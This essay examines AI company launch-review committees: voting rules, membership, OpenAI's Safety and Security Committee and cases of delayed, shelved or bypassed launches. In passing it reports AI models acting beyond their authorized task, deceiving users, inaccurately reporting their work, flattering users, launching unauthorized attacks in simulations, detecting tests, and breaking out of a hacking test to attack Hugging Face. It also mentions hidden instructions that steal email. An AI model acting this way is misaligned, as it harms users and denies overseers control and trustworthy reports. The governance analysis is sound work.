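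Okafor's dissent favored the launch. Records tend to include only the warnings that came true, but a company that wants to learn from its decisions also needs to know when its committee was too cautious. Members could add a forecast for this purpose. Okafor might put the chance of a confirmed leak in the first month at 5%, and the others at 30%. One launch would prove very little, but after thirty the company would have a fair idea of whose estimates to trust.

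The board's reasons show why an override needs its own entry in the record. The first is a factual claim that can be checked against the April tests. The second is commercial pressure, and a director who has to sign a statement citing a rival's launch may think harder about whether it belongs among the reasons.

A secretary who does not work for the product team should write the record within two days of each vote, before anyone knows how the decision turned out. Dissenters should write their own entries. Nobody should edit the text afterward, and dated corrections should go underneath. Most cases need far less. For a routine clearance, the question, the decision and a name are enough. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses of AI had received more than 900 submissions, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, and a full record for each would make the few important ones hard to find.

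### How much should be public?

Meta's Oversight Board publishes its rulings, and a ruling on a Facebook post rarely contains anything dangerous. The Courier record is riskier to publish because an account of which hidden instructions worked would show attackers how to steal email. The company can put the technical evidence in an annex for the regulator and an outside reviewer, and keep the question, the vote, the conditions and the override in the public version. It could publish the failure rate after fixing the flaw, with a deadline of perhaps 90 days so that it could not withhold the rate indefinitely by leaving the flaw unfixed.

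A harder objection is that records create legal exposure. If Courier seriously harms someone, the victim's lawyer will show the committee's vote to a jury. In the case against Meta and YouTube, the evidence included internal documents in which employees described addiction as a product goal. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible, or to send everything through them in the hope that attorney-client privilege applies. But privilege protects legal advice, and sending a test result to a lawyer does not make it legal advice. Writing little is also risky, because gaps in their records hurt the Boeing directors. A careful record at least includes the company's reasons alongside the warning.

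Still, a record of an override will sometimes cost a company a lot of money, however carefully it is drafted. Legislators could reduce that cost without hiding the facts by letting companies file decision records confidentially with a regulator. Federal banking law allows a bank to show privileged documents to its supervisor without losing the privilege against everyone else. A similar rule for AI companies should cover only the legal advice in a record, because if it also covered the votes and the evidence, victims would have no way to prove who knew what.

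The remaining worry is that people speak less freely when they expect an audience. Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee, whose members learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared the discussions before and after in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). Less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data, but they took less part in the back-and-forth and conformed more. An AI company's committee would probably react similarly, and perhaps more strongly, since its members can lose their jobs.

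The model record avoids much of this problem because it contains members' positions and reasons but not their discussions, so they can still think aloud, change their minds and ask naive questions. The board and the regulator would see how each member voted, while the public version would give only the count. The Federal Reserve also staggers its disclosures, publishing a summary of each meeting after three weeks and the transcript after five years. An AI company could publish the vote and the conditions three months after a launch and the written dissents after two years, when the model would probably be obsolete and its flaws of little use to an attacker. For a model that customers can download and keep, the technical annex should stay confidential for longer.

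## Who should sit on the committee, and what do they need?

Schuett and colleagues conclude that most of an ethics board's value depends on its members and on whether they are willing and able to pursue its purpose. A charter's rules on appointment, pay and removal affect how willing members are to object. The charter can also give them the time, staff and access to information they need to make well-founded objections.

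### Choosing the members

A committee needs both insiders, who are better informed, and outsiders, who are freer to object. American research law requires this mix on institutional review boards, which must have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not vote on a study in which they have a conflicting interest. At an AI company, the same rule would stop the head of a product team from voting on that team's launch. But four insiders can outvote one outsider, so a committee with binding power should have a majority of outsiders.

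No small group can cover every subject. The psychologists on OpenAI's Expert Council were well placed to judge adult mode, but they would have had little to say about Astra's attack on a browser. A committee can keep a small permanent core and invite specialists, who could even vote on cases in their field. The committee has to choose the specialists itself, or the company could pick people who would vote its way.

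The boards that Schuett and colleagues compare range from 8 members at Google to 22 at Meta's Oversight Board. A large board can take more cases and include more kinds of people. A launch committee may have to meet the same evening, which is much easier with five to nine members. However, one member's conflict of interest matters more on a committee that small.

Google's council failed partly because the company chose two controversial members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee pick the first members, who then choose their own successors. This keeps the company from gradually filling the review committee with allies, but the members may pick people who think as they do. The board of directors could reduce that risk by confirming each choice.

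Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never a disagreement with how the member voted. Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms and can renew twice. If the company decides on renewals, a member near the end of a term has a reason to please it. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are always near the end of a term because they serve for only one year. A non-renewable five-year term would remove that incentive, but the committee would lose experienced people.

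Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or $15,000 a year for the usual two meetings. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six figures. Members won't spend much time on the work if the pay is low, but high pay gives them something to lose. A company can limit the risk from high pay by fixing the fee for the whole term in advance. Shares are worse than fees, because a member who delays a lucrative launch may lose money. Barring shareholders from voting would exclude most employees of AI companies, but they could still attend and advise.

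### One split, four results

If four members of a seven-person committee favor a launch and three oppose it, the result depends on the voting rule. The last two columns of the table show how each rule would perform over many launches if each member independently had a 40% chance of noticing a real danger and a 5% chance of objecting to a safe launch.

| Rule | Result of the 4–3 split | Dangerous launches stopped | Safe launches stopped |
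|---|---|---|---|
| A simple majority (4) must approve | Launch | 29% | Under 0.1% |
| Two-thirds (5) must approve | No launch | 58% | 0.4% |
| Two-thirds (5) must object | Launch | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| Any member can call a ten-day hold | Ten-day delay, then a vote | 97%, for ten days | 30%, for ten days |

A two-thirds rule can make a committee much stronger or much weaker, depending on whether the vote is to approve the launch or to block it. If a charter requires a two-thirds majority for "all decisions", whoever words the motion can often determine the result.

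If any member can call a hold, the committee will catch nearly every danger, because only one person has to notice it. But it will also delay three in ten safe launches, or about two-thirds of them if it has 22 members. Delaying that many is tolerable if each hold lasts ten days, but not if it lasts six months. A sensible combination would let any member call one short hold per launch, with a written reason, and then require two-thirds of the committee to approve.

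Absences can change the result too. If two of the four supporters miss the meeting, the opponents win 3–2 under a rule that counts a majority of those present, as Meta's board does. If blocking a launch takes a majority of the full committee, the three opponents are one vote short and the product ships. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a high majority or quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, can bias a board toward inaction. Inaction is cautious only if the launch is on hold until the committee decides; otherwise, members could help the product ship by not attending.

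Real members are not independent of one another, although the table assumes they are. They read the same reports, so if the tests missed a flaw, all seven will probably miss it too, and a better voting rule can't fix that.

### What members need besides a vote

A company can mislead its committee without lying. Schuett and colleagues note that it might withhold information, overemphasize good news, send papers late or hide the important page in a long document. Members therefore need to see the raw test results and question the testers without a manager present. One member could also sit in on a testing team's meetings. Schuett and colleagues expect managers' reports to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports perhaps too negative, so members should check both against what internal auditors and outside reviewers find.

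Early access to results helps little if committee members don't have time to read them. If the charter gives the committee ten working days, a member who works two hours a week has four hours to study the model. Full-time members would be best, but few qualified people are available full-time. It is more realistic to expect fifteen to twenty hours a week, with staff to do the groundwork. Any member should also be able to call a meeting at a day's notice. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person and two days' notice of a remote one, a schedule better suited to rulings on old posts than to decisions about an imminent launch.

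A review committee needs engineers who can rerun a suspicious test. It also needs its own lawyers, because the company's lawyers may already have advised the executives that the launch is fine. To provide both, AI companies could copy the rules for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a listed company's accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an audit committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay what the committee considers appropriate. Meta funds its Oversight Board's budget of about $20 million a year by paying a trust several years in advance, so it can't easily cut the money after an unwelcome ruling.

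The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit committees to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting problems. A review committee should give employees the same way to report safety problems. It needs at least one member with experience handling confidential reports, since a careless investigation can reveal who made them.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Aviation offers unusually direct evidence about insiders with real authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs and test results on its behalf, even though the manufacturers pay them and manage their careers.

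After the two 737 MAX crashes, the House transportation committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certifying employees who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When the FAA questioned 32 of these employees in 2021, about a third still raised concerns about their independence. These figures don't measure how often employees approved parts they should have rejected, and the second sample is small. But the respondents had the backing of a federal agency, which no AI company's review committee has, and many still felt vulnerable to pressure.

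Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the certifiers a manufacturer picks and assign its own specialists to advise them. The manufacturer may not stop the certifiers from talking to the agency. The act also bars supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with the certifiers' work, for instance by threatening them or assigning them conflicting duties. Violators face civil penalties.

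The same act created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had reorganized the management of its certifiers, and the panel thought the new structure made interference less likely. But it thought retaliation was still possible through salaries and through the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn. An AI company that puts employees on its review committee should therefore not let anyone whose launches they review decide their pay, promotion or dismissal.

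### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has the formal power to halt a release, and its members include experts. The chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee had four members in 2025, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Sam Altman had left the committee the year before. Kolter can attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information its board receives on AI safety.

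#### Independence from the company

In 2025, all the members except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements with California and Delaware gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain complained in early September that OpenAI had not yet named one. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board, so OpenAI appears to have met the condition about seven weeks early.

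Christiano is a strong choice for independence of mind. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also works as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

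If the other members stayed, Christiano's arrival brought the committee to five members, three of whom are also directors of the company. The committee's voting rule, which OpenAI has not published, may matter more than his appointment. Under a simple majority, the three directors could outvote Kolter and Christiano. If a launch needed two-thirds of the committee, or four votes, Kolter and Christiano could block it together.

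A director who sits on both boards can still act independently. Adam D'Angelo, whom Inside Philanthropy lists as a committee member, is the only current director who voted to fire Altman in 2023. But he is the chief executive of Quora, whose chatbot service Poe has offered OpenAI's models, so he has a business interest in what OpenAI releases.

Similar ties affect the foundation's full board, which might be able to overrule the committee. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined in July. They joined the boards of both the foundation and the company, and Not For Private Gain points out that their employers are prominent customers that OpenAI profiles on its website. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer helps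 deliver this training, even though it covers when directors should oppose the company.

#### Time and staff

All the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time helping them oversee the company. By September the foundation had hired several people to give away money but still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

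The company must give the foundation staff and resources free of charge, but the agreement detailing this is not public. The committee may have more help than outsiders can see. But if the helpers are borrowed employees, they will eventually return to managers whose launches they have examined. When the committee's role became part of the state agreements in 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. A year later, the public still can't tell whether it has hired any.

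The committee also depends on the company's testers. OpenAI and the Financial Times still disagree over whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the newspaper reported that existing teams took over the work. OpenAI replied that its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

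In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks. Specialists may well do better work this way, but someone has to consider the risks together, because a model that is good at both hacking and AI research could be more dangerous than either specialist reports. At OpenAI that person is presumably Jain, who is part of management. The committee needs at least one technical employee of its own who reads all the specialists' reports.

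Outside evaluators could fill part of the gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The evaluators would be most useful if they could report their findings, and any complaints about access, directly to the committee.

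#### Employees who bring problems to the committee

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three argue that the dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

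The letter gives only their side of a disputed case. They deny leaking to the press and say their contacts with outsiders followed the company's norms at the time. Wang says she opened an executive's sensitive email by accident, through access she had already asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. OpenAI may have had good grounds to fire them. But even if it did, employees who can't tell what the three did wrong will tend to keep quiet.

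The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The committee could add a protection modeled on the Boeing reforms. Before firing anyone who tests models or has raised a concern with the committee, the company would have to tell the committee why, and a member would interview the employee. The company could still dismiss people for real misconduct, but the committee would hear about possible retaliation from the employee as well as management.

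## Have review committees stopped launches?

Review committees have delayed AI launches, and a few have stopped products. But no committee is publicly known to have kept a frontier model off the market when the company's executives wanted to release it. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because its current and former leaders testified about its safety reviews in a lawsuit.

### Two formal requests for delay

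Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024. He alleged that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On May 12, the defense called Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as a witness.

Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models "many other times" by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

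Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that a review committee has affected launches at a leading AI company, and he was in a position to know. But he testified for OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial quote him as saying that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that the committee had formally delayed models, but in the transcript Kolter said more cautiously that it had "requested" delays. OpenAI's agreement to those requests does not show that it would obey an order.

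The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Six months before the trial, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025), so the requests could have concerned anything from weapons to mental health. He also declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release. It is unclear whether the requests came before or after October 2025, when California and Delaware wrote the committee's power to halt releases into their agreements with OpenAI. A request made before then rested only on the board's own resolution.

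The informal delays may be more revealing than the two formal ones. A question can delay a launch only if the company waits for the answer, so OpenAI seems in practice to wait for the committee's final review, although its Preparedness Framework doesn't require it to. If so, the committee has something close to the "effective approval right" that California's memorandum describes.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Executives may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may request only delays that executives find tolerable. Two requests are too few to tell which. If executives had a 50% chance of resisting each formal request, independently of the others, they would still accept the first two a quarter of the time (½ × ½).

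One delay from this period is public. In July 2025 OpenAI was about to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Altman announced on X that the company needed more time for safety tests and to review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not withdraw the model later. The model came out on August 5, about three weeks late. This could be one of Kolter's two cases, but Altman didn't mention the committee, and nobody has publicly linked the delay to it.

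The August 2026 delay of Astra cannot be one of them, because it came after the trial. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development because its Preparedness Framework required it to. Axios did not attribute the slowdown to a committee.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measure whether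 a model stays within its authorized task and whether it accurately reports what it has done.

This is a real stop, and it risked losing OpenAI business. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI was keeping a promise it made after the GPT-4o rollback in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and the decision didn't depend on a new capability threshold.

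None of the public accounts credits a committee with the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the choice to the company, and Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral". Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate would have made the final decision, though the Safety and Security Committee may have had a say in private. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

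The stop applied to one version of the model. OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model while working on the flaws, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. For customers, the result was closer to a delay of a month or two.

The decision also left the older model, GPT-6 Astra, on sale. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the finding may overstate the danger. But a committee with power over live products would have had good reason to ask whether Astra met the standard OpenAI had just used to stop GPT-6.1.

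### Panels of executives that said no

Clearer examples of committees stopping products predate ChatGPT. *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021), by the Reuters reporters Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin, describes several. After weeks of internal discussion, Google's cloud business turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help it decide whom to lend to. Google also blocked features that would have analyzed people's emotions. IBM rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system, and Microsoft restricted software that could mimic voices. A panel of executives or other leaders made each decision.

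These panels could say no because their members already ran parts of the company, so nobody had to force management to comply. The evidence is limited because it comes from interviews with the companies' own heads of AI ethics, who had reason to describe their panels as effective. The stakes were also lower than for a frontier model. Losing one lending client would have little effect on Google, but GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to run OpenAI's main products.

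### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the maker of Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outsiders in 2018. The board could only advise, but when it concluded in 2019 that facial recognition was not reliable enough to be used ethically on body cameras, Axon agreed not to sell the feature.

The board later spent about a year discussing whether a few police departments should try out drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even this limited trial. On May 24 of that year, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, along with cameras police could watch live. The board had never reviewed this use, which went far beyond the trial it had just opposed.

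The board objected publicly that day. On June 5 Axon paused the project, and on June 6 nine board members announced their resignations. Smith said that he had wanted to start a public discussion and that the delivery date he had mentioned was not a real launch schedule. He also regretted that members had left before Axon could address their questions.

The vote, the announcement and the resignations are undisputed, but it is less clear what stopped the drones, because the public outcry, the board's statement and the threat of resignations all came within four days. Like OpenAI with its adult mode, Axon went ahead over its advisers' objections and retreated once other people objected too. Still, because of the vote, reporters covering the announcement could write that Axon's own experts had opposed a much smaller version of the plan.

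Axon kept its promise on facial recognition for six years, until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The technology had improved by then, so the company may have had good reasons to change its mind. But it didn't need anyone outside Axon to agree that the original objection no longer applied.

### The Deployment Safety Board

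A company can also avoid an objection by not asking the committee. The *Musk v. Altman* trial covered two alleged examples, both involving the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up in 2021 to review powerful models before release.

#### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee who testified about the test, did not think the model was very dangerous but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

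The bypass is well established. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. In June 2024 it told the New York Times that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft ran the test, so it appears to have made the decision. It is unclear how much OpenAI's executives knew in advance.

OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident. Keach Hagey wrote in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the breach in the meeting. The incident added to the directors' distrust of Altman before they fired him in November 2023, although former director Helen Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", rather than any single event, had led to the firing.

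If a review rule binds only one company, a partner that already has the model can easily bypass it. OpenAI could have prevented this by waiting for the board's approval before giving Microsoft a version for public use.

#### GPT-4 Turbo

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, is about whether someone tried to skip a review by claiming that the rules didn't require one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified by video that Sam Altman had falsely told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo.

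Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway, according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo instead said that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. If Murati is right, the attempt to bypass the review failed.

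Molo described his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed Molo's account was true, so his answer isn't evidence for it.

Altman denied the broader charge of dishonesty, testifying that he had not been trying to deceive the board and did not think he had misled people he did business with, KTVU reports. He acknowledged a "breakdown of trust" and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. He may have sincerely misunderstood what the lawyers had told him. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes Murati's broader complaint that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". If true, that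 would make an innocent explanation less likely.

The trial ended without a finding on whether Altman had misled Murati or whether OpenAI had skipped a review. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

In Murati's account, the review went ahead because one senior executive checked what another had told her. If skipping review required a written exemption from the committee, a chief executive who claimed that the lawyers had cleared a launch would have no exemption to show the engineers who release it.

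Other testimony described a board that knew too little to intervene. Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board "not being very informed about things", according to Lopatto (2026). Natasha McCauley, another director who voted to fire Altman, said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

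When OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Safety and Security Committee had held its powers under the state agreements for almost nine months. Those agreements put it in charge of overseeing safety and security in model development and release, so preventing models from escaping was part of its job, even though its explicit power is to halt releases.

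OpenAI's staff had several warnings but let the tests continue after the June 27 alert and resumed them after the July 4 server crash. The team that noticed the agents' messages in May had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who led the response to the crash did not understand the significance of what the team had seen.

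In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses the blunter "should have". OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face if it had been running on the tests.

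Nothing public shows that anyone told the committee about these warnings. Its first known involvement dates from July 21, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role in the attack. The company said it was conducting a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their impact. A week later, it said it would go over the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

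In the August summary, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, "who can stop a run" and who can approve restarting it, but doesn't mention the committee.

It seems more likely that nobody told the committee about the June alert than that it knew and mistakenly agreed to let the tests continue, because the employees who saw the early signs failed to inform even the colleagues handling the July crash. If nobody told the committee, it had no chance to act, and a stronger veto would have made no difference.

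Members of Congress have also had trouble getting details. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, called OpenAI's failure to take more drastic action "reckless" and complained about redactions in its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that its answers were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he requested. Internal messages could show whether anyone considered telling the committee in June.

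Other companies' experience doesn't show whether a better committee would have helped. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic has no standing review committee, and Meta's "leadership team" consists of managers, so similar accidents happened under three different arrangements. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident the most serious of the three, but OpenAI's models were also unusually capable, and three companies are too few to tell whether the severity was due to its committee or its models' capabilities.

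### What happens when any worker can stop the line

Other industries stop work far more often. At Toyota's car factories, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord. A team leader comes to help, and the assembly line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. At the company's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line, according to a 1992 Harvard Business School case study by Kazuhiro Mishina.

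The ratio of about twelve to one suggests why the system is practical. Toyota makes it very easy to raise a concern but stops production only for the few that nobody can resolve quickly. A review committee works similarly if any member can call a short hold but blocking a launch takes a larger vote.

Medicine has better evidence on results. Doctors sometimes cause dangerous infections when they insert a catheter into a large vein. Around 2000, an intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital gave nurses a checklist and the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues reported in *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (2004) that the infection rate fell from 11.3 per 1,000 days of catheter use in early 1998 to zero in late 2002. In a comparison unit at the same hospital, it fell from 5.7 to 1.6.

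The study can't isolate the effect of the nurses' authority because the unit made four other changes at the same time, including staff training and a cart that kept all the supplies in one place. Rates also improved in the comparison unit, so some of the gain may have had other causes. The nurses also had an easier judgment to make than a launch committee does, since anyone can see whether a doctor has washed their hands, but it takes expertise to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

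Authority to stop work is of little use to people who are afraid to use it. Crew members on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, were allowed to halt unsafe work. The rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 of them, after managers accepted a misleading result from a critical pressure test. In a confidential survey a few weeks earlier, only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal, according to the New York Times. The survey doesn't prove that fear kept anyone quiet that day, but a company that gives workers the authority to stop work should check whether they believe they can use it.

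### How much can so few cases show?

The table sorts the AI and police technology cases by what happened to the product.

| Case | What happened | Who decided | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopped** | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Shelved; successor launched in November | OpenAI; no individual named | None |
| Google, IBM and Microsoft products, by 2021 | Rejected or restricted | Panels of executives | Made the decision |
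| Axon facial recognition, 2019 | Dropped; police trial began in 2025 | Axon | Advised against it |
| **Delayed** | | | |
| Two or more OpenAI models, by May 2026 | Delayed; length unknown | Not public | Formally requested two delays; caused others by asking questions |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | About three weeks late | Altman announced it | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Slowed in August; launched in September | OpenAI; no individual named | None |
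| **Objection overruled** | | | |
| Axon's Taser drones, 2022 | Announced, then paused | Axon's chief executive | Had voted 8 to 4 against a smaller trial |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2026 | Work continued for two months; later shelved | OpenAI's executives | Objected unanimously |
| **Review bypassed** | | | |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Tested on the public | Microsoft | Did not review it beforehand |
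| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Launched | Disputed | Reviewed it, by Murati's account; Musk's lawyer denied this |

The attack on Hugging Face is not in the table because it involved no launch.

This list can't provide a reliable success rate, because each case became public for its own reason, such as a lawsuit, a leak, a resignation or a company's wish to look responsible. Committees probably have unreported successes, since a product team that expects an objection may fix the problem before the review or never propose the feature. Executives may also have overruled objections without anyone leaking the story, and nobody knows whether these cases outnumber the unreported successes.

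OpenAI's prominence in the list is misleading in a similar way. It has given its committee more formal power than the other leading companies have given theirs, and it has also had to answer more questions in court. A company with a much worse record could look better because it has never faced such a trial.

A few cases can still show what is possible, however common or rare such events are. Kolter's testimony shows that a committee of directors can get a launch delayed, at least when executives don't resist. The Axon and adult mode cases show that a company can go ahead after most or all of its advisers object. The India test shows that a company can give the public access to a model before the reviewers have seen it.

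No review committee is publicly known to have kept a product off the market when executives still wanted to launch it. Until that happens, the evidence for the power of OpenAI's committee consists of the wording of its agreements and two requests that the company chose to grant.

OpenAI could publish how many launches Kolter's committee has reviewed, how many objections it raised and the outcome of each, without naming any models. This would make the committee's two formal requests for a delay much easier to interpret. They would amount to one launch in five if it had reviewed ten by May 2026, but one in fifty if it had reviewed a hundred. In the second case, an outsider would want to know whether the other 98 launches were safe or the committee was too busy to look closely.

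## Should the committee block launches or only object in public?

No review committee is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model that executives wanted to launch, so the case for giving committees that power rests more on argument than on experience. In this debate, a "veto" means any power to stop a launch, including a binding recommendation that the board can overrule.

### The argument for a veto

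1. People who gain from a launch tend to underestimate its risks.
2. They can ignore advice at little cost to themselves.
3. Some launches can do harm that nobody can undo.
4. A committee whose members gain nothing from the launch would judge those risks better.
5. So such a committee should be able to stop a launch.

Self-interest plausibly distorts judgment, but not always. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o because users liked it, although some testers felt uneasy. But it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its developer conference, and no committee is known to have forced it to. The argument for a veto holds even if executives are wrong only some of the time, because a veto does little harm when they and the committee agree.

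A company can easily ignore advice that nobody else hears about. OpenAI kept working on adult mode for about two months after its council objected in private. Axon's ethics board objected to the Taser drones in public, and the company paused them three days later. The claim that advice is easy to ignore is the weakest support for a veto, because a company could make advice harder to ignore just by publishing it.

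Whether the harm is permanent depends on the launch. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded or undo an epidemic it helped someone start. But OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in about a day, although it couldn't reverse decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

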